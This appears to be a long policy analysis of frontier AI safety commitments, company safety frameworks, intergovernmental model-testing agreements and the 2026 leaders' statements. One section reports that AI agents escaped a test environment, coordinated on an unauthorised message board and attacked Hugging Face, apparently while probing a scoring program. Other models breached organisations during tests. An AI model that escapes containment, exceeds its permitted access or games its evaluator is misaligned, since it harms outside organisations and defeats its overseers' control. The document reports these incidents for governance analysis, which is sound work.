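The companies made an unqualified promise to assess risks before deployment, but promised to do so "before and during training" only "as appropriate". A company can therefore skip assessing risks at the design stage if it considers an early assessment inappropriate. The companies' examples of mitigations were security for unreleased weights and changes to a system's behaviour, with no mention of training data or training objectives.

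The provisions for outside checking are weaker still. In the last paragraph of the text, the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework. A company can keep this promise by stating that it involves no outsiders. The text doesn't provide for any inspection or penalty, so a company that breaks its word mainly risks embarrassment.

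### The promise not to develop or deploy

In the fourth paragraph, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, if mitigations cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. This commitment goes further than anything the governments agreed to.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at serious help to a novice who wants a biological weapon, and its tests show that a new model exceeds it. The company first adds mitigations such as refusal training and filters. If it then judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it can release the model. Its promise to stop development and deployment applies only if no mitigation is good enough. The company itself chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the mitigations. It should take input from its home government when choosing the threshold, but again only "as appropriate".

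The preamble also contains an escape clause. The companies state that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, provided that they explain the change publicly. Read literally, this allows a company to drop even the promise to stop, in paragraph IV, as long as it publishes its reasons. On a stricter reading, companies may change their methods but must keep the promise. The wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

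### Which companies published a framework

Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous abilities of frontier models. The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia had missed the deadline, since METR still listed it as having no published framework in March 2025.

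Six companies had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts these two as failures as well, for a total of eight out of twenty. It also points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Some companies outside China had not published one either, including Inflection, whose co-founder Reid Hoffman had said when the companies signed that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France.

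The commitments probably increased the number of frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had adopted frameworks before the Seoul summit, but for most of the others a framework was new. The early adopters promised in part what they were already doing, so in Kal Raustiala's terms they complied without the commitments having much effect on them.

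### What became of the promise in the frameworks

The Seoul promise to stop covers both development and deployment, but only some of the companies' frameworks do. Of the twelve frameworks in the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine contain conditions for halting deployment, eight contain conditions for halting development, six contain both, and one, Cohere's, contains neither.

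METR also counts commitments generously. Microsoft's is among the clearest, a promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Amazon promises only not to deploy. Nvidia refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without saying when that would be. Naver concedes that "in theory" there may be systems it should not deploy.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches the framework's highest threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. However, the chief executive or a designee makes the final deployment decisions and can accept any remaining risk.

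In describing when a risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind says it may treat its security as adequate if it matches that of competitors' models with similar capabilities or risks. If every company used that test, they could all be equally badly protected and still comply with their frameworks.

xAI's case shows how easily a company can move a threshold. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its final version, in August 2025, did not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber attacks. The final framework does contain some numbers. One condition for release is that the model must be dishonest in less than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether models lie. Very few people would hire an accountant on those terms.

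Few of the mitigations in these frameworks concern design. Microsoft, Magic and Cohere mostly list refusal training, filters, monitoring and restrictions on access. Amazon is an exception because it also reviews its training data to remove material that could cause unsafe behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested this kind of filtering, but the passage METR quotes does not describe what Amazon removes or how well the filtering works.

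### How complete the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. A framework scores zero on a criterion it does not mention and 100 per cent on one it meets to the highest standard. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

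The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so a large part of the shortfall does not come from a lack of knowledge.

The lowest scores are in the areas that matter most for safety by design. No company committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and none scored above 10 per cent on that criterion. The frameworks therefore cover the hazards everybody already expects, which is consistent with the objection from unknown failures. Every company also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The companies did much better on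 who decides whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent.

These scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The most important limitation is that the study measures what companies wrote, which can make them look more or less careful than they are.

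### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

The best study of whether AI companies keep such promises concerns an earlier set. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them independently scored all sixteen companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

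Companies met 53 per cent of the indicators on average, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The average probably overstates their performance, because many companies that don't develop models for generating images or sound still received full marks for labelling such content.

The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another, but only the lower figure is possible with eleven zeros and a top score of 66.7. A zero means that outsiders cannot tell whether a company's weights were protected. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures private, and they had not promised to disclose these measures.

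Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, though the study was not designed to test this.

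The table combines the two sets of scores with METR's findings on the promise to stop. A dash means the company was not among the sixteen in the White House study.

| Company | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | White House score (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 33% | 83% |
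| G42 | Yes | Yes | 24% | – |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | Yes | No | 16% | – |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | No | Yes | 11% | – |
| Naver | Yes | No | 10% | – |
| Cohere | No | No | 8% | 43% |

The White House scores are much higher mainly because Wang and colleagues gave full credit for any adequate public evidence that a company had taken a step, while Stelling and colleagues marked down vague or conditional wording. Google is the clearest example. It has a good record of visible activity, but its framework is full of phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Neither study shows what a company would do if its best new model crossed a threshold and a competitor was about to release a similar one.

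### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic, which had the highest-scoring framework, answered part of that question in February 2026. Until then, its Responsible Scaling Policy contained one of the most explicit promises to pause. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which get stricter as models become more capable. Under version 2.2, which METR quotes, if Anthropic had a model that needed third-level security and could not yet provide it, the company would not train another model that was equally or more capable. If a training run reached that point, Anthropic said, "we will pause training" until the security was in place.

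Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. "Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy" (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a policy built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (Semafor, February 2026) and "The end of voluntary pauses" (Transformer, February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

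The argument for this change is that if one company stops while others continue, another developer will still release the dangerous model, perhaps with less care, and the company that stopped will lose its influence over what happens next. On this view, a pause makes sense only for a company with a large enough lead.

Critics answer that the new condition removes the pledge when it is most needed. Companies are most tempted to skip a safety step in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead. Every competitor can reason the same way, so none would stop. Stelling and colleagues had already warned, about earlier frameworks, that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards decline across the industry. The Seoul commitments contain no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, although the escape clause arguably allows the change if the company explains it publicly.

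The critics are right about the value of the pledge, since a promise to pause matters only when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage. But the argument from competition is also serious, and Abbott and Snidal's theory predicts this problem for soft commitments when cheating is tempting. The argument supports a rule that would stop competitors too, which no company can write for itself. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's announcement but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The EU and California have since written safety frameworks into law.

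## Agreements between governments to test models together

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides how outsiders take part in testing its models, if at all. Governments have also made agreements with one another about testing, but these cover only their own AI safety institutes and the methods, staff and findings that the institutes will share. No developer is a party to these agreements, so if a joint test finds something alarming, the institutes can tell the developer, but the agreements don't oblige the developer to act.

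### The British and American memorandum

The British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after both announced their institutes. A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement that normally has no legal force. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend" to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do research together and share information about all their activities. They would only "explore" staff exchanges.

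The most concrete item is a plan for at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The institutes can test such a model without a developer's permission or any exchange of trade secrets. However, the developer has already released the model, so the results can influence only later models.

UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* lists shared access to models among the terms of the deal, but this term does not appear in the official summary. According to the summary, information sharing is subject to national laws and contracts. This limit is important because a developer that lets one institute see an unreleased model can set terms on who else learns about it.

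Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

### The partnership with Canada and its renewal

Britain and Canada announced their partnership in May 2024, when Canada was still setting up its institute. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments said they would make arrangements for temporary staff postings and share computing resources. The British institute would also share its priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, a public computing facility, for joint research. The ministers planned to work towards a memorandum of understanding.

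The UK and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work.

The first is standards. The governments will collaborate on interoperable standards so that each country can recognise security practices that meet the other's standard, which could spare companies from proving the same thing twice. They will also identify "priority areas for future cooperation" on common international standards, which leaves the choice of what to work on for later. They do not name any existing standard, including EN 304 223, which grew out of guidelines that agencies from both countries had endorsed.

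The second area is information sharing. The governments will improve their arrangements, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports where appropriate. This is probably the most useful clause, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and intelligence agencies already have secure ways to exchange such material. However, outsiders cannot tell whether anything passes through these channels. The governments will also share lessons on making their societies and economies more resilient, which helps people cope with dangerous models but does not make the models safer.

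The last area is technical cooperation. The governments will establish regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier models, emerging risks and evaluation methods, but they will only explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities". These activities are the closest the agreement comes to testing models together, and they are among its least certain parts. "Coordinated" could also mean that each institute runs its own test and they compare results afterwards.

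The promise on staff exchanges has also become weaker. In 2024 the governments said they would put measures in place to facilitate exchanges, but two years later they were exploring the idea. The renewed text does not mention shared computing. The older promises may still stand, since the governments describe the new text as building on the first partnership. But they do not say how many people have moved between the institutes or name any model that the institutes have tested together.

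### Germany and the other partners

Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on 30 June 2026, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce as *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. The governments will align their research priorities, exchange expertise, and share best practice on evaluation, including what advanced AI means for cyber security. The statement does not mention joint tests or access to models.

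Germany's minister, Dr Wildberger, added the reservation that the cooperation reflects Germany's membership of the EU and the powers that the EU's AI Act gives to the EU AI Office, the European Commission body responsible for general-purpose models. A bilateral statement cannot transfer those powers to Germany's own institute or to Britain's. A government that already has binding AI rules therefore has less freedom in what it can promise a partner.

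The table compares the four texts.

| | UK–US, April 2024 | UK–Canada, May 2024 | UK–Germany, June 2026 | UK–Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing together | At least one test intended, on a public model | Shared expertise to support testing | Shared best practice only | To be explored |
| Staff exchanges | To be explored | Measures promised | Exchange of expertise, no postings mentioned | To be explored |
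| Standards | Work with other governments intended | Regular exchange of information | Not mentioned | Collaboration promised |
| Access to unreleased models | Not in the official summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Britain also made a pact with Australia in May 2026, and France and Germany announced their own partnership in July. Interest in the British institute had grown after it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said in Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Other governments can learn methods from Britain, but they still need a developer to give them access to an unreleased model before they can test it.

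### The international network

Ten institutes and government offices launched a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on the Seoul Statement of Intent. They represented Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose to work on research, testing, guidance and inclusion. The members planned to build common best practices for testing, and this work "may include" joint tests and sharing the results of national tests. They qualified their plans in all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could share nothing and still comply with the statement.

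At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator. The American institute had dropped the word earlier that year, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as a pivot away from safety. The institute has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

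The network's narrower focus helps because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test properly. Without that agreement, one institute has little reason to trust another's results. A shared method for measuring danger does not settle how much danger is acceptable, however. The members first published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluation, in which software puts many questions to a model and scores the answers. After a meeting in Seoul in 2026, they published a best practice document on how to define the aim of an evaluation and choose suitable tests (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The intergovernmental Paris Call of November 2026 also mentions the network.

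### How a joint test works

One of the network's joint tests examined how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the test aimed to build a better, shared way to test models across many languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States is the only founding member of the network not listed.

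In a simplified example of a joint test, the institutes might check whether a model that refuses to help with a fraud in English also refuses in Kiswahili.

1. They agree on what counts as a failure. A model might refuse at first and then give half the answer anyway, and every institute has to score that in the same way.
2. They choose a model that all of them can use, and fix its version and settings, because a change in either could alter the answers.
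3. They write one set of requests and have fluent speakers translate it. A clumsy translation could make a request sound harmless, or make it so confusing that the model refuses for the wrong reason.
4. Each institute puts the requests to the model in its own languages and records the answers.
5. People score the answers, or another AI model does. If a model does the scoring, people check a sample, since it may be worse at Kiswahili too.
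6. The institutes compare the results. If the model refused 95 requests out of 100 in English and 70 in Kiswahili, they check the translations and the scoring before they blame the model.

Testing models in many languages suits a group of governments because few institutes have experts in all of them. Countries with little influence over frontier developers can still contribute language expertise that the developers may lack.

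A gap like the one in the example could also point to a weakness in the model's design. The developer may have used mostly English examples to train the model to refuse, and could add Kiswahili ones next time. The institutes could recommend this, but the developer would decide whether the improvement was worth the cost.

### How early institutes get access

Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. The institute would also give the companies feedback on how to make their models safer.

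Developers also give the British institute access to their models voluntarily. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked about making pre-deployment tests mandatory. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the institute tested models before and after deployment "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. It had tested more than 30 models in under two years. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations given access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

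So the institute often gets access to models before the public does. But the ministers did not say how long before release. It could be six months or two days, and the difference determines whether there is time to fix any serious problems.

This access proved fragile in 2026. A US executive order provided for the American government to preview certain models before any other partner, again on a voluntary basis. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer has complied with the order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the government reportedly shortened the review from 90 days after lobbying.

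On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. This was the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. He also said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

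Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an official who called this the policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

The American government wanted to go first so that it could secure its own systems before foreign partners received models that could attack them. However, the request also showed that the 2024 memorandum gave Britain no protection. Washington could restrict British access without breaching any agreement, since neither government had made a firm promise about access in the published summary.

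Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute would again be able to test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain and Canada published their renewed partnership the next day. The partnership does not cover what either country would do if access stopped again.

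### Whether a test can change the design

A test can change a model's design only if it happens while the developer can still alter the model and the developer acts on the results. The agreements between governments include neither condition.

Staff at the British institute spent five months building its latest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and expected to use it for months. The first time they used it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through without human help. The model took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish report.

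The simulated network had no human defenders, and the institute had removed the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. A well-defended company would be a harder target. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute still called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, which both passed the test. Both models had carried out original security research of a kind the institute's staff had not seen before.

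OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter safeguards against riskier cyber requests. OpenAI also required extra security checks for wider access. These sensible measures filter requests and limit access, but they don't change the model's design. There is no public sign that OpenAI changed the model's training because of the test, or that the test prompted the safeguards. The institute published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

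Supporters of the institutes can reply that frontier developers release new models every few months, so a test result that comes too late for one model can still influence the next, and regular feedback may change how a developer trains its models. This argument is plausible and is the best case for the present arrangements, but it is hard to verify because developers seldom explain why they changed their training. Feedback also helps less when abilities jump between models, since a developer may learn little about the new model from a weakness in the old one.

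Testing earlier would have its own drawbacks. A partly trained model changes from week to week, so results go out of date quickly and may understate what the finished model can do. Giving more governments access to unreleased models also creates more opportunities for theft. These are reasons to test at a few agreed points during training, on the developer's own computers, rather than to wait until the model is nearly ready for release.

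A short agreement could go further by committing each government to require developers in its own country to give an institute access at set points in training, and to respond to the institute's findings in writing before continuing. Governments would probably need legislation to keep this commitment, which may be why they have so far promised only what their institutes can do alone. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, opened his institute's expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also offers developers the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they are free to decline.

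## The leaders' statements of 2026: New Delhi, the Call for Control and the US-China dialogue

Ministers and officials made most of the agreements on testing, but in 2026 presidents and prime ministers also took positions on frontier AI. In February, 86 countries signed a declaration in New Delhi that required almost nothing. In September, the leaders of 20 countries called for mandatory testing and an international institution. The United States and China, where developers train most frontier models, were not among the 20, but a few days later their governments agreed to hold talks of their own.

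### New Delhi and Evian

The New Delhi summit followed those at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Representatives of 86 countries and two international organisations signed its joint statement, which calls for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI, according to The Brussels Times. The signatories included the United States and China, and about three times as many countries signed as had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They made no binding commitments but listed voluntary initiatives, such as working together on AI research, and stressed that everyone should share in the benefits of AI.

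The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier, so signing the New Delhi declaration was a change. But during the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser on science and technology, said his government firmly opposed any global governance of AI. The United States could hold both positions because the declaration did not oblige it to accept any governance.

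The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the declaration anyway. He conceded that its commitments might not be very substantial, but thought it mattered most that governments were making commitments at all. The declaration is one of the few texts on AI that both the United States and China have signed, which supports his view. However, a government could sign it without changing anything it was doing.

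The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 17 June, during their summit in Evian, France. The theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". It puts speed next to safety and concerns deployment, when developers have already made most design choices.

A dispute about access overshadowed the lunch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the American government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and on 12 June the company took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He wanted democracies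 to regulate together, starting with cooperation between their security agencies, and to keep the most advanced systems away from authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of risks and give countries a place to cooperate. He said tech companies should not be left to handle AI safety alone, but the tasks he listed for the forum did not include checking what companies do.

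### The attack on Hugging Face

The tone changed after OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

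METR published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Other developers had similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Meta also revealed that its models had hacked other organisations during testing (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

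These incidents happened during testing, so a promise to test models before release would not have prevented them. The developers' containment, a design measure, had failed. More testing could increase the risk if developers run the tests on computers with a route to outside networks.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. These predictions are personal judgements that nobody can check, but they came from people who knew the technology well. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development.

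### Who signed the Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their Call for Control at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because its president and prime minister both signed.

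Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

Press counts differ slightly. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries plus the Commission in the copy the Dutch government published a day later. The Straits Times' list has 21 entries including the Commission, so the higher figure may include the Commission twice.

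France is not on the launch list, although its president, Emmanuel Macron, was close to the project. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes an emerging alliance between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway, and reports that Macron discussed AI regulation with the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, around the time of the launch. This may explain why some accounts treat France as a signatory. In November, France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call, which builds on the Call for Control, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

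The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India were also missing at the launch. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

These absences matter because ten of the twelve companies with safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in countries that did not sign the Call at its launch. The exceptions are Cohere, in Canada, and G42, in the United Arab Emirates. Canada could therefore start by addressing Cohere's weak framework.

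### What the leaders asked for

The leaders call on companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also say qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks. This is firmer than the Seoul commitments, which let companies exclude outsiders altogether.

The word "mandatory" is puzzling, however, because the leaders address this demand to companies. A test becomes mandatory when a government requires it by law, and the leaders do not promise such a law anywhere in the Call. A company could write a protocol that makes tests compulsory for its own staff, run them, and change the protocol the following year, which would be close to what companies already do under their frameworks.

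The leaders also want governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The proposal on incident reports is the most relevant to that summer's events, because a government that had learned in April how Anthropic's tests went wrong could have warned other developers before July.

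To make this work, governments would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, who receives the report and how soon. If a rule gave developers three days from discovery to report that an agent had left its test environment, OpenAI would have had until 23 July, a week after Hugging Face told the public. A reporting rule would therefore work best if developers also had to monitor their tests closely enough to notice an escape as it happened.

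In their most ambitious demand, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. They do not say what the thresholds should be. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the Call is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a mandatory testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate all the details.

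The Call contains little about design. The leaders want AI to "remain under human direction, oversight and control", but they make no specific demand about training data, training objectives or containment. They also do not ask for slower development, although several heads of AI companies had publicly done so days before. The Straits Times also noted this difference. Governments that want many signatures have good reason to leave out a slowdown.

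The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the proposal for an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). On the same day, he welcomed a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI about the risk of losing human control.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, was unimpressed. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology. A global agreement would take years to negotiate, he says, while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws instead, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

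Spielkamp is right about how long a global agreement would take. But existing laws are harder to apply here than he suggests, because hacking offences usually require intent, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors would probably have to use other laws, or legislators would have to write new ones on negligent testing. His proposal doesn't conflict with the Call, since governments can enforce their own laws while they negotiate.

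The follow-up has been modest so far. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting on 28 October, but not all of these countries had signed in September. Romania had not signed by then, for example, though its foreign minister attended the meeting and offered to share his country's expertise. Støre reported a consensus that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. According to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, experts from interested countries will study how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms.

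### What kind of institution

The leaders who want an international institution have different models in mind. Støre compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. They can do this because countries have agreed to let them in and uranium can be weighed and sealed.

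The comparison only partly works for AI. An inspector who found one copy of a model's weights could not rule out a second. But training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide. An agency could therefore probably verify where large training runs take place more easily than what a model has learned.

Zeff and colleagues report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Its members, mostly finance ministries, central banks and regulators, agree on standards, apply them at home and review one another's progress, but the board cannot force them to comply.

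If Carney's body worked the same way, governments could set it up much faster than an inspectorate, since it would not need a treaty. The United States and China already belong to the Financial Stability Board, so they know the format. But the board relies on national regulators with legal power over banks, and most countries have no regulator with similar power over frontier developers. A stability body for AI might therefore agree on good standards that few of its members could enforce.

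After the launch of the Call, Macron gave a different reason for wanting an organisation, saying it was necessary to keep the most capable models from being concentrated in a few hands, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*. This is partly a demand for access, and it could conflict with safety, because every additional holder of a dangerous model might misuse it or have it stolen.

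Olivier Faure, the leader of France's Socialist Party, suggested regular meetings of experts and heads of state, modelled on the UN's climate panel and climate conferences. He also wanted a national body to test AI systems before companies could sell them, much as a medicines agency tests drugs. Such a body could have legal powers from its first day, without waiting for other countries.

All of these bodies could write standards without American or Chinese participation, but to verify what frontier developers do, they would need access that the American and Chinese governments can refuse. The third task in the Call is to convene states when a model crosses a threshold. Governments must first agree on that threshold, which they did not manage to do after Seoul.

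### The American position and the White House Accord

President Donald Trump opposes most restrictions on AI development. Shortly before the launch of the Call, he vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Støre said Trump's view was that only beating China mattered, though this is a critic's paraphrase.

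There is a reasonable case for the American position. The United States has legal authority over most frontier developers and does not need an international body to use it. The directive of June 2026 took two models offline almost immediately, which no UN institution could have done. A global rule could also slow American companies while Chinese ones secretly ignored it.

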